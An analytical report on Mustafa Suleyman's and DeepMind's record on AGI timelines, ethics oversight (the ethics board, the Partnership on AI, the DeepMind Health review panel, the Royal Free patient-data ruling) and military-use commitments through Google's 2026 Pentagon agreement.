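Still, the two founders' estimates were far apart. Suleyman gave twenty years as a rough minimum, while Legg thought AGI would probably arrive sooner. Twenty years from December 2016, when Suleyman spoke, is the end of 2036, the last year of the range to which Legg had given 90% of the probability in 2009. Assuming AGI hadn't arrived by the time Suleyman spoke, Legg's 2009 curve gives about a 91% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2036. His 2011 answers, which covered a wider range of dates, give about 72%.

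It is too early to say that Suleyman was wrong. *Futures of Intelligence*, a newsletter-style compilation, collected widely differing forecasts in February 2026. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected "general AI" in July 2033. A 2023 survey of 1,714 AI researchers implied an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047, and a panel of 43 professional forecasters gave AGI only a 12% chance by 2043. *Futures of Intelligence* also warns that experts and expert forecasters had underestimated recent progress. Suleyman's date lies between the earlier and later forecasts.

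Even if Suleyman's estimate of 20 years proves correct, it wouldn't show that people could safely ignore the danger in 2016, because nobody who was unable to measure how far away general AI was could rule out its coming early. In his 2011 answers, Legg put a 10% chance on human-level AI within about eight years and 50% within about 18. If Suleyman's 20 years was his middle estimate and his uncertainty was similar in proportion, he should have allowed a 10% chance of general AI within about nine years, or by late 2025. How much that chance matters depends on how long the safety problems take to solve, which nobody knew.

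Suleyman also didn't treat distance in time as a reason to worry less about other dangers. He wanted AI to help with global warming, though much of its harm lies decades ahead. People act on it now because its causes build up slowly and are hard to reverse. Someone worried about AGI could argue for starting early on similar grounds, since researchers may settle on a design, and companies may come to depend on it, before anyone knows how to make it safe. The founders' own essay treated the coming decades as time to prepare.

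### Did existential risk crowd out nearer problems?

Suleyman's "distraction" remark was a complaint that films and famous entrepreneurs had taken up too much of people's limited attention. Over the previous year, Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk had all warned about AI. Business Insider mentions a deleted comment in which Musk said robots could start killing people within five years. An executive who had to answer questions about such claims could reasonably feel that they left little time for anything else.

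But a subject can overshadow others without reducing the attention they get. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a year about the dangers of AI, 80 of them about present problems such as bias and privacy. Warnings from famous people then raise the total to 400, of which 100 are about present problems. Existential risk now overshadows those problems, whose share has fallen from 80% to 25%, but there are still 20 more articles about them than before. To show that the debate was doing harm, Suleyman would have needed evidence that the number of articles about present problems had fallen, or that it would have risen faster without the warnings, and the reports of his talk include no such evidence.

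Swoboda and colleagues examine a later version of the argument, in which talk of existential risk leads to hype and investment, gives technology executives too much influence over policy, and draws politicians' attention towards future problems. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused this, and suggest that the success of ChatGPT produced both the investment and the fear. More investment also wouldn't necessarily distract from present harms, since it could pay for work on them. Their paper deals with the debate of the 2020s, so it doesn't show what happened in 2015, but Suleyman likewise didn't show that more talk about extinction leads to less work on everything else.

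In 2023 the AI researcher Timnit Gebru described talk of existential risk as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Suleyman, an executive at one of those companies, had called it a distraction in 2015. He and Gebru wanted to discuss partly different things instead. Mizroch reports that Suleyman thought the hype was overshadowing AI's potential to help with food insecurity, global warming and income inequality. Those are reasons to build AI quickly, whereas Gebru was worried about harm that AI was already doing.

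Suleyman also warned at Disrupt London that developers could build their own biases into machine learning systems. Brown reports in *DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman* that Suleyman hoped designers would examine their choices openly and use the technology to rebuild the world with fewer of those biases. This is a real problem that a company can work on before AGI exists.

In January 2015, DeepMind's founders signed an open letter, alongside Hawking and Musk, that called for research on making AI safe and beneficial. The accompanying research agenda covered jobs, privacy, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, as well as the danger of losing control of superintelligent machines. It evidently treated work on one set of problems as compatible with work on the other. At the time of Suleyman's talk, DeepMind employed about 140 researchers, while the AI ethics team Google was assembling had only three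 or four people. Google could have expanded the ethics team regardless of newspaper stories about the Terminator, and Suleyman said it intended to.

Suleyman held this view for longer than he stayed confident about control. In September 2023, he still saw "like 101 more practical issues" to talk about, according to *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'* (Confino, 2023).

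## What oversight did Suleyman promise, and what came of it?

At DeepMind, Suleyman repeatedly said that people outside his own teams would check the company's work. He told reporters that Google would make its ethics board public, announced a partnership of technology companies to agree on good practice, and invited independent reviewers into the health business he ran. The ethics board met at least once, but DeepMind wouldn't say who was on it. As Suleyman announced it, the partnership had no power over its members, and the health reviewers could criticise DeepMind but couldn't overrule it. DeepMind also spent years seeking a legal structure that would limit Google's control, until Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in 2021.

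### The ethics board

The founders had made the ethics board and the ban on military use conditions of selling DeepMind. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, report that the founders wanted independent technologists and ethicists to oversee the company's AGI technology. Facebook offered them a bigger payout but wouldn't accept the conditions. In January 2017, The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* quoted Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, as saying that Google's offer wasn't the best one financially and that the promise of a neutral board helped decide the matter. Tallinn added that he didn't know the details of the negotiations.

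A more recent account suggests the board mattered less in DeepMind's choice of Google. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, says Suleyman was the DeepMind leader most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board. But it reports that Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, and that he turned Facebook down because Mark Zuckerberg didn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. The founders probably had several reasons for choosing Google, and Suleyman may have cared more about the board than Hassabis did.

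Google didn't mention the ethics board when it announced its purchase of DeepMind, and the public learned of it from a leak. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* said it had "no idea" what the condition meant. Afflictor's *An Ethics Board Will Have The Authority* reproduces a more definite account from Ars Technica, which said the board would decide how Google was allowed to use DeepMind's research.

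Hodson later gave the most specific description of the board's powers. According to a person familiar with the deal, DeepMind and Google signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract drafted by senior barristers in London, in the year before the sale. It prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own and put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist, under the control of the Ethics Board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the contract, but said that ethics oversight had been "a priority for us from the earliest days".

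If Hodson's source was right, the board had far more formal power than a company's ethics adviser normally has. But that power depended on somebody agreeing that DeepMind had built AGI, and Hodson doesn't report how the contract defined AGI or who would decide. By Legg's own standard, even minimal AGI hadn't arrived by December 2025. If the contract used a similar standard, Google could have put nearly twelve years of DeepMind's research into its products before the board gained control of anything. Google would also have had a strong commercial reason to argue that DeepMind hadn't yet built AGI.

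The board had not yet met when Suleyman promised in June 2015 to make it public. According to Metz and colleagues, it first met on 14 August 2015, more than 18 months after the sale, in a conference room beside Elon Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk, who had invested in DeepMind before the sale, attended, as did Google's co-founder Larry Page and the investor Reid Hoffman. About a month earlier, Musk and Page had quarrelled at a party about whether AI would destroy humanity.

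By the end of the year Musk had helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor to DeepMind, and Hoffman later joined its board. *Book review* quotes a passage in which Mallaby describes Hassabis's anger that the two men had listened to DeepMind's plans and "then used what they had heard to double-cross him". That is Hassabis's side of the story, and Musk might have backed a competitor regardless of what he heard at the meeting, because he had tried to buy DeepMind himself in 2014 and resented losing it to Google.

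Even so, the meeting gave DeepMind a practical reason to distrust outside overseers. A board has to see a laboratory's plans to judge them, and people who understand AI well enough to do that may also be able to use the plans themselves. DeepMind could have reduced this risk by choosing members with no financial interest in AI, such as the ethicists in the founders' original condition, or by keeping the most sensitive technical details out of the meetings. Neither precaution required hiding the members' names.

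The Guardian only ever got one on-the-record answer about the board, from Hassabis at a press conference in January 2016, two years after the sale. He said DeepMind had convened the board and it was "progressing very well", but it was internal and discussed confidential matters. The board reportedly had control over AGI, but Hassabis said its main purpose at that stage was to educate its own members, so there was nothing major to announce.

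Suleyman still hadn't named the members when he spoke at the Disrupt London conference that December. He said DeepMind needed the board to oversee its own efforts, and that it was no good for technologists to ignore social and political consequences (Nature World News, 2016). This is a good reason to have a board, but it doesn't explain why the names were kept secret. According to the same report, Suleyman had wanted to publish them a year earlier. Somebody at Google or DeepMind may have stopped him, or he may have changed his mind.

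In January 2017, a DeepMind spokesperson defended the delay more fully, telling The Guardian that it was crucial to bring in independent experts from outside AI and that these experts needed a lot of time to catch up with the field. Nick Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, also argued that a board concerned with long-term issues should do its work well rather than quickly. He said he couldn't think of another case in which a small company had obtained such a mechanism from a large buyer.

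Bostrom's argument justifies the board's slow start better than its secrecy. Lucid.AI, a small company in Texas, had named all six members of its own ethics board. Publicity later caused problems for Google, though. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) describes an eight-member advisory council that Google created to guide its development of AI, with four meetings planned for 2019. Google cancelled it after just over a week because of controversy over several members. Anonymity would have spared the members the controversy, but it would also have kept critics from objecting to them. Google could close the council so quickly because nobody outside the company had the power to keep it open.

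It isn't clear when DeepMind's board stopped working, or whether anybody formally ended it. Metz and colleagues describe only the first meeting. In 2019, Hodson wrote of the board as still operating and reported, from another anonymous source, that all three founders sat on it. If so, they were helping to judge their own company. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that an ethics board consisting mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. This may have been a successor to the old board or the same board with new members, but it was far less independent than the one the founders had asked for.

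### The Partnership on AI

On 28 September 2016, Suleyman announced that DeepMind had joined Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft in forming the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) wrote that its main purposes were to provide a forum for open discussion of the benefits and challenges of AI and to "formulate best practices" on some of the hardest ethical questions. He also hoped that people in other fields would find it easier to understand and assess the companies' work.

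He wrote twice that the Partnership would build new models of "accountability", but didn't explain who would be accountable to whom. His announcement gives the Partnership no power to inspect a member's systems, penalise a member or delay a product. It can recommend practices, but each company decides whether to follow them. A company that ignored a recommendation might face some embarrassment if outsiders noticed.

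Voluntary standards can still be useful. A company may hesitate to take an expensive precaution if it fears its competitors will skip it, and an agreement among them reduces that fear. In 2016 few governments had rules for AI, so it was reasonable to start with the largest developers. But companies that write their own standards have reasons to choose ones they can easily meet. The Partnership's two interim co-chairs, Suleyman and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, both worked for founding members.

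The Guardian reports that Suleyman said the Partnership would complement the ethics board, not replace it. Four months after the launch, the newspaper found that the Partnership hadn't done much, though that was very early to judge it, and Apple was about to join. The Partnership did fulfil Suleyman's promise that the companies would create a forum.

### DeepMind Health and the Royal Free records

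DeepMind Health is the closest test of Suleyman's ethics in practice, because he led it. DeepMind launched the unit in February 2016 to build Streams, a program that would warn doctors when a patient's condition got worse. Hospitals would pay based on how well it performed. Suleyman, whose mother had been an NHS nurse, hoped it would help hospital staff act sooner.

Months earlier, on 30 September 2015, the Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust in London had signed an agreement with Google UK Limited, an affiliate of DeepMind. According to Inside Privacy, the agreement let DeepMind process about 1.6 million partial patient records to test a system for detecting acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The records contained identifiable information about people who had come for treatment in the previous five years.

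On 3 July 2017, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the UK's data protection law, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act by providing the records. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) lists several shortcomings, including that the trust hadn't adequately told patients it would use their data in the test. The commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, saw huge potential in the creative use of data, but said patients wouldn't reasonably have expected the trust to use their data this way. People generally expect the doctors who treat them to read their notes, but they have much less reason to expect a hospital to give a technology company notes from up to five years earlier to test a new product.

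The ICO asked the trust to sign an undertaking to do four things:

- establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials
- explain how it would respect its duty of confidence to patients
- complete a privacy impact assessment
- commission an audit of the trial, which the commissioner could publish

None of these required the Royal Free to stop working with DeepMind. The ICO could fine an organisation up to £500,000, but it didn't fine the trust. In *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, the law firm A&O Shearman considered a fine hard to justify, because the failure had to be of a kind likely to cause substantial damage or distress.

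The ICO's finding was against the trust, not Suleyman's unit at DeepMind. But DeepMind was a party to the project, and before accepting the patients' records, a more careful partner could have asked what the trust had told them.

Suleyman had also set up a panel of independent reviewers to scrutinize the unit. In May 2016 he promised that DeepMind wouldn't contract or pay them, and that they would be "free to speak publicly about what we're doing". The panel's membership was public, unlike the ethics board's, and included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. The panel planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. But it first met in June 2016, almost nine months after the Royal Free agreement, so it could not question the transfer of records before the trust signed.

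According to several people whom Hodson interviewed, panel member Mike Bracken resigned in December 2017 because he feared that the panel was more window-dressing than real oversight. He had asked Suleyman to give its members the powers of non-executive directors, who can take part in a company's decisions, and Suleyman "scoffed". A DeepMind spokesperson had "no recollection" of the incident.

Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, told Hodson that it delivered "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, because its members owed DeepMind no duty of confidentiality. Huppert had a point, since directors usually have to keep a company's secrets, and a reviewer with a vote might have been less free to warn the public. But Bracken's complaint was about what happens after the warning. The panel could change DeepMind's behaviour if the company listened, but otherwise its members could only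 hope that hospitals, journalists or regulators would listen.

### Did Suleyman keep his promise about patient data?

In 2016 Suleyman wrote that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". By the end of 2017 he had agreements with four large NHS hospitals. Google announced its own health division on 8 November 2018, and five days later news came that DeepMind Health would be joining its parent company's health work. Hodson found through freedom of information requests that DeepMind had given its partner hospitals only three days' notice. DeepMind wouldn't say when merger discussions began, and said the short gap between telling the hospitals and telling the public was in the interests of transparency.

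Hodson thought Suleyman's promise seemed to have been broken. DeepMind replied that none of its hospital contracts had yet moved to Google, and that they would move only if the hospitals agreed. It added that Streams could become a Google service without making patients' data available to other Google products.

The protection DeepMind described in its reply was real, but narrower than what Suleyman had promised. He had ruled out any association between patient data and Google's services, and DeepMind itself said Streams would become one of those services. Patient records would then be associated with a Google service even if they stayed inside Streams and the rest of Google never saw them. The contracts hadn't been transferred when DeepMind replied, so the promise, read strictly, may not have been broken yet. After the transfer, DeepMind could keep the promise only by removing the patient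 data, which would have made Streams useless.

Suleyman also couldn't guarantee the promise alone, because Alphabet owned both DeepMind and Google and could reorganise them. The hospitals were better placed to insist on it, since DeepMind needed their consent to transfer their contracts. Patients, whose data was at stake, had no such veto. DeepMind said "we all agreed" that the merger made sense, and that it would bring increased resources. That may be true, and a larger company might run a hospital service more reliably, but it doesn't explain why hospitals that had chosen to work with DeepMind learned about the change so late.

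### The attempt to become independent

Hassabis had always told employees that DeepMind would remain an independent company, which he saw as the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. After the sale, DeepMind's leaders tried to recover some of that independence inside Google. According to Singh's summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, their proposals included a partial spinout from Alphabet and a legal structure of the kind that non-profit groups use. The founders reportedly argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021, after Suleyman had left DeepMind for a job at Google.

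The talks cast some doubt on how strong DeepMind's earlier contract with Google was. If the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement gave DeepMind legal control over AGI, its leaders had less reason to spend years asking for a new structure. Perhaps the agreement covered only a finished AGI, and they also wanted a say over everything that came before it. Or perhaps they had found that a board has little power when the owner controls the budget, the computers and the appointments.

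DeepMind was in a poor position to bargain. It lost £282 million in 2017, when it spent £200 million on staff alone. It billed other Alphabet companies £54 million that year, most of which it would have lost if it had left and Google had stopped buying its services. Under a new legal structure, it would still have needed money for researchers and computers. Alphabet had spent heavily on DeepMind and had an interest in keeping control of whatever it produced, so it might have accepted advice but was unlikely to give up the right to ignore it.

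*Book review* blames Suleyman's disappointments partly on his character, concluding that he lacked the political skills for the role he wanted. He may have handled some negotiations badly. But Alphabet refused DeepMind independence even though Hassabis, who had more authority and a much stronger scientific reputation, was running it, so better political skills might not have been enough.

In April 2023 DeepMind announced that it would merge with the Brain team, Google's other main AI research group, under Hassabis. The founders' main protection was then their influence from inside. Hodson had explained that this might work because many researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Google would rather keep them than lose them to Facebook or Apple. Suleyman more broadly defended building a dangerous technology in order to guide it. "I don't see this as a contradictory position,"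 he told Metz and colleagues, because the goal was to reduce the harms without giving up the benefits.

This kind of influence depends on who holds which job. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported in August that Hassabis would become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and hand over DeepMind's daily operations. Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the unit and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis wrote that he felt AGI was "close at hand" and wanted time to influence what came next. He could still persuade others in his new posts, but he would no longer make the everyday decisions about what DeepMind builds and when.

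Suleyman and Hassabis have since looked for safeguards elsewhere. In 2023 Suleyman pointed to public benefit corporations, which have a stated public purpose as well as a duty to make money, and he had set up Inflection AI as one. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) quotes him as saying that he and other founders had "genuinely tried to adopt the precautionary principle". This at least writes the public purpose into the company's legal structure from the start, before there is a buyer to negotiate with, but the company's own directors and shareholders still run it. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Hassabis asked the United States to create a watchdog outside the companies, with the power to screen the most advanced models and, if the dangers grew, to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

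## What did Suleyman and DeepMind say about weapons, and does it still hold?

DeepMind's ban on military use no longer holds. Google sells DeepMind's AI to armed forces, and since April 2026 has let the Pentagon use it in classified work for any lawful purpose. Suleyman and his co-founders had made the ban a condition of selling their company, and he later clashed with Google over a military project. He left Google in 2022 and now works for Microsoft, another Pentagon supplier. He also signed statements against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. Those statements were much narrower than a refusal to work for armed forces.

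### What Suleyman said in 2015 and 2016

Suleyman seems to have said almost nothing in public about autonomous weapons in these two years. In *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*, Mizroch's report of Suleyman's London talk on 5 June 2015, Suleyman complains about "Terminator coming to blow us up", but he meant the popular story about AI, not weapons that armies might buy. Mizroch mentioned the ban on military use but didn't quote Suleyman on it.

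Fortune's account of Suleyman's San Francisco talk on 10 October 2016 is mainly about jobs. His "human in the loop" remark there was about Google's AI systems in general, and reports of his Disrupt London appearance that December focus on subjects other than weapons. The open letter he signed in January 2015 mentioned autonomous weapons but only called for research. The clearer evidence of his position comes from 2017 and 2018.

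### The condition of the 2014 sale

The ban that Google accepted in 2014 was DeepMind's broadest commitment on weapons, but the contract isn't public, and accounts of it differ. Mizroch wrote that Google couldn't use DeepMind's work for "military or intelligence purposes". Describing the ban at a Bloomberg conference in Paris in 2018, Suleyman said DeepMind had received assurances that its technology would never go into weapons or surveillance systems, according to the Daily Herald's *Silicon Valley must consider tech ethics, DeepMind co-founder says*.

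The difference matters because much of what an army does involves neither weapons nor surveillance. Under Suleyman's wording, Google could have sold DeepMind's technology to an army for translating documents or planning food deliveries, but under Mizroch's it couldn't have.

Both versions applied only to DeepMind's technology. "That is the position we continue to hold," Suleyman said in Paris, while thousands of Google employees were petitioning against Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. His statement could be true as long as Maven used nothing from DeepMind, but he still opposed the project. Slashdot's *DeepMind Co-founder Leaves Google After a Rocky Tenure* quotes a New York Times report that he became "a key voice" in keeping DeepMind's technology out of military use, and that these efforts led to a clash with Google over Maven. This is stronger evidence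 of his views than a signature on a letter, because arguing with an employer is usually riskier.

DeepMind's technology became much harder to separate from Google's after DeepMind merged with Google's Brain team in 2023. The combined unit builds Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Taken literally, the 2014 condition would now stop Google from selling its best AI to any armed force, so Google has far more to gain from dropping it than it did when DeepMind was known for AI that played Atari games.

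### The open letters of 2015 and 2017

On 28 July 2015, at a conference in Buenos Aires, AI researchers published an open letter against autonomous weapons (reproduced by Stop Killer Robots, 2015). Their definition included armed quadcopters that hunt for people matching set criteria, but excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because people choose the targets.

They argued that such weapons could be feasible within years and that a global arms race was almost inevitable if any major military power pushed ahead with developing them. Unlike nuclear weapons, these would need no rare or expensive materials, so armies could mass-produce them cheaply, and terrorists and dictators would eventually buy them on the black market. The signatories also feared a public backlash against AI as a whole. They therefore asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human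 control".

That wording doesn't cover defensive systems, such as a battery that shoots down incoming missiles, and the signatories didn't define how much human control is meaningful. An operator who has to approve 100 machine-selected targets in an hour has 36 seconds for each, and people would disagree about whether that counts as control. The signatories weren't against all military uses of AI, since they thought it could make battlefields safer for civilians. They were asking governments to act and promised nothing about their own work.

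More than 20,000 people signed. Stop Killer Robots names 14 of the best known, including Hassabis but not Suleyman or Legg, but the list is too short to show whether those two signed.

Suleyman certainly signed the next letter, which company founders sent to the United Nations on 20 August 2017. The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) lists him and Hassabis for DeepMind, but not Legg. A copy in the Dutch government's official publications, Officiële bekendmakingen, lists only Suleyman for DeepMind, so Hassabis may have signed later.

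The founders warned that autonomous weapons would let armies fight on a larger scale than ever and faster than people can comprehend, and that hackers could use the weapons for other purposes. UN experts were due to hold their first meeting on the subject the next day, but the UN had cancelled it because a few countries hadn't paid their contributions. The founders urged governments to double their efforts at the meeting, now planned for November, and to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

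The signatories didn't ask for a ban, although most people remember the letter that way. Conn (2017) presented it as a call for one in the institute's own announcement, *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*. Morris (2017) noticed that the letter was "more circumspect" than the press release, but his headline also described it as a call for a ban: *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*. A government could have answered the letter with a treaty, export controls or a rule about human supervision. Suleyman may well have wanted a ban, but signing the letter doesn't prove that he did.

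Signing the letter was consistent with Suleyman's 2015 complaint that talk of extinction was crowding out nearer problems, since the researchers had said autonomous weapons were years rather than decades away. Elon Musk also signed it. In Paris a year later, Suleyman called Musk's predictions about AI and extinction "far-fetched to say the least".

### A promise about their own conduct

In July 2018, DeepMind's founders publicly pledged not to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Defense One's *Google DeepMind Researchers Join Pledge Not to Work in Lethal AI* (2018) counts them among more than 2,400 people who signed. The signatories called for laws against such weapons and promised, in the meantime, to "neither participate in nor support" their development, manufacture, trade or use, according to the text reproduced in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*. DeepMind also signed as an organisation.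 In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist who later resigned from the company, names Legg and Hassabis among the signatories and says all the co-founders signed.

The pledge still does not restrict most military work. A signatory could help an army analyse satellite photographs or improve a missile's guidance, provided that a person chose the target.

Google's AI Principles, published a month earlier after it decided not to renew its Maven contract, were stricter about weapons than the pledge. As Turner quotes them, Google wouldn't build AI for any weapon meant or used mainly to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury. That covers the missile regardless of who picks the target. Google also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". But the Principles didn't ban all military use, and Google's chief executive, Sundar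 Pichai, said the company would go on working with armed forces in fields such as cybersecurity and training. The Principles contributed to Google's decision that year to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract.

### Google removes the exclusion

On 4 February 2025, Hassabis co-authored a post announcing new AI Principles that no longer excluded weapons and surveillance. He gave some of his reasons in an interview for Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He wanted research on defences against cyber and biological attacks that use AI, which he thought could put defenders ahead of attackers. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but noted that "some countries are building them". He has also argued that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail.

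The first of these reasons doesn't explain the change. The old Principles already allowed work on cyber defence, because its main purpose isn't to injure people. The argument about democracy could justify weapons work, since a democracy that refuses to arm itself may lose to an armed dictatorship. Turner replied that even someone who fully accepts this argument could limit the uses Google supports, such as by allowing missile defence but not autonomous targeting.

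Google now decides case by case whether the benefits of a project substantially outweigh the harms. Hassabis told staff that the company's principles hadn't changed. Turner objected that this couldn't be true because Hassabis had removed two explicit prohibitions. Turner is plainly right about the text. Hassabis may have meant that he would still turn down the same projects, but he hasn't made those decisions yet, so outsiders can't hold him to them.

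DeepMind's staff were already protesting before the change. In May 2024, about 200 of them, some 5% of the workforce, asked the company in a letter to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. The letter linked to a report on Google's cloud services for Israel. Google and Amazon share a $1.2 billion contract there, Project Nimbus, which Google has said isn't intended for sensitive weapons or intelligence work. In April 2025, TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* described the founders' 2014 condition as a pledge that "is no more" and reported that Google was selling DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries.

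### The Pentagon agreement of April 2026

Google went further on 27 April 2026, when it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes the contract's clause on weapons. Google doesn't intend its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", and the Pentagon "should not" use them that way. Google also accepts in the contract that it has no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

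Lawyers read the clause as much weaker than the bar on these uses that IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) describes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI pointed out that "should not", unlike "shall not", creates no obligation the company could enforce. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center said that "appropriate human oversight" needn't mean a person who steps in between finding a target and firing at it. Even a person in that position might not be much of a safeguard. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* quotes Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, as saying it is "almost impossible for a human operator to meaningfully review" hundreds of targets that AI selects in a short time.

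Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI had said it kept full control of its safeguards in a similar deal. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Bullock said Google would have to remove a safeguard if it stopped the government from doing something lawful. He added that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so the comparison could change.

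Google was under pressure to sign. Its rival Anthropic had insisted on firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and telling defence contractors to stop using its products. Google had many government contracts to lose. But this pressure explains Google's decision to sign better than it explains why its terms were looser than OpenAI's.

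More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, had asked Pichai to refuse. They argue in Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026) that refusing all classified work was the only way to guarantee that Google had no part in such harms, since it might never learn what the Pentagon did with its models. This is the strongest argument against the deal, because a company can't enforce even a well-written limit if it can't see what its customer is doing.

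Turner had spent two months on a different approach. He wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body that would advise Google's leaders, and sent it to Hassabis. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who hadn't given him an assessment by the time Google signed. Turner is an unhappy former employee giving his own account, but he also reports something in Google's favour. The company stopped bidding for a military drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. Google's reviewers can evidently refuse a project when its purpose is obvious beforehand, but under the April agreement they may never learn the purpose.

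Staff protests ended Google's part in Maven in 2018 but didn't stop this deal. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, and that layoffs had weakened workers across the industry. Turner resigned in June, and two more DeepMind staff, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Kirsch said Google seemed to have "limited visibility" into how the Pentagon used its AI, according to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Liguori told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she also objected to Google's work for Israel. Google answered that it reviews all such contracts against its policies and AI principles.

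No public evidence shows that Google's models have selected targets on their own. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone. The researcher worried about the precedent, because the Pentagon could expect the same terms for later models that are small and fast enough.

### Suleyman at Microsoft

Microsoft already had a long history of military work when Suleyman joined in March 2024. In 2019, after employees objected to a contract to supply headsets to the US Army, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended the contract, saying Microsoft wouldn't withhold technology from institutions that democracies elect to protect them. Suleyman had no part in that policy, but it was public when he chose to join.

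On 4 April 2025, Ibtihal Aboussad, a Microsoft engineer, interrupted Suleyman's speech at the company's fiftieth-anniversary event. She accused him of claiming to use AI for good while Microsoft sold AI weapons to the Israeli military. "Thank you for your protest, I hear you," he replied, without saying whether the accusation was accurate or what he thought Microsoft should sell. Microsoft dismissed her within days.

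That August, The Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report. It had disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said Microsoft doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

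This was a limit on surveillance rather than weapons, and Smith announced it, so we can't infer much from it about Suleyman's influence. It shows that a supplier can cut off a military customer when it learns of a forbidden use. But Microsoft acted only after journalists published the story, and journalists have a much harder time finding out what happens on a classified network.

In 2026 Microsoft also accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful purpose" terms, according to Nolan. It did more than Google to resist the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic. Turner notes that Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit and Google didn't. The agreement and the brief were both company decisions, and Suleyman doesn't seem to have publicly explained how he reconciles the agreement with the pledge he signed in 2018.

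### Which commitments still stand?

| Commitment | What the signatories or company ruled out | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of the 2014 sale | Military use of DeepMind's technology, or only weapons and surveillance, depending on the account | Google no longer observes it, and how it ended isn't public |
| Letter of July 2015 | Nothing in their own work; they asked governments for a ban | Selling AI to an army couldn't break it |
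| Letter of August 2017 | Nothing in their own work; they asked governments for protection | Selling AI to an army couldn't break it |
| Google's AI Principles, June 2018 | Weapons, and surveillance that breaks international norms | Google withdrew both exclusions in February 2025 |
| Pledge of July 2018 | Taking part in or supporting lethal autonomous weapons | DeepMind and its founders haven't publicly withdrawn it, but critics say they have broken it |

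Suleyman's opposition to military work inside Google isn't in the table because it was never a formal commitment. It lapsed when he left, and replacing it would have required a contract or a policy.

Turner thinks that anyone who signed the 2018 pledge and stayed at Google after April 2026 should explain how staying is compatible with the pledge, renounce it or resign. In his view, they are helping to supply the best AI they can build to a military that wants autonomous weapons, after their company gave up its right to refuse. The natural defence is that selling a general tool isn't the same as supporting everything a customer does with it. If "support" covered all of that, the people who make the Pentagon's word processors would also be in breach.

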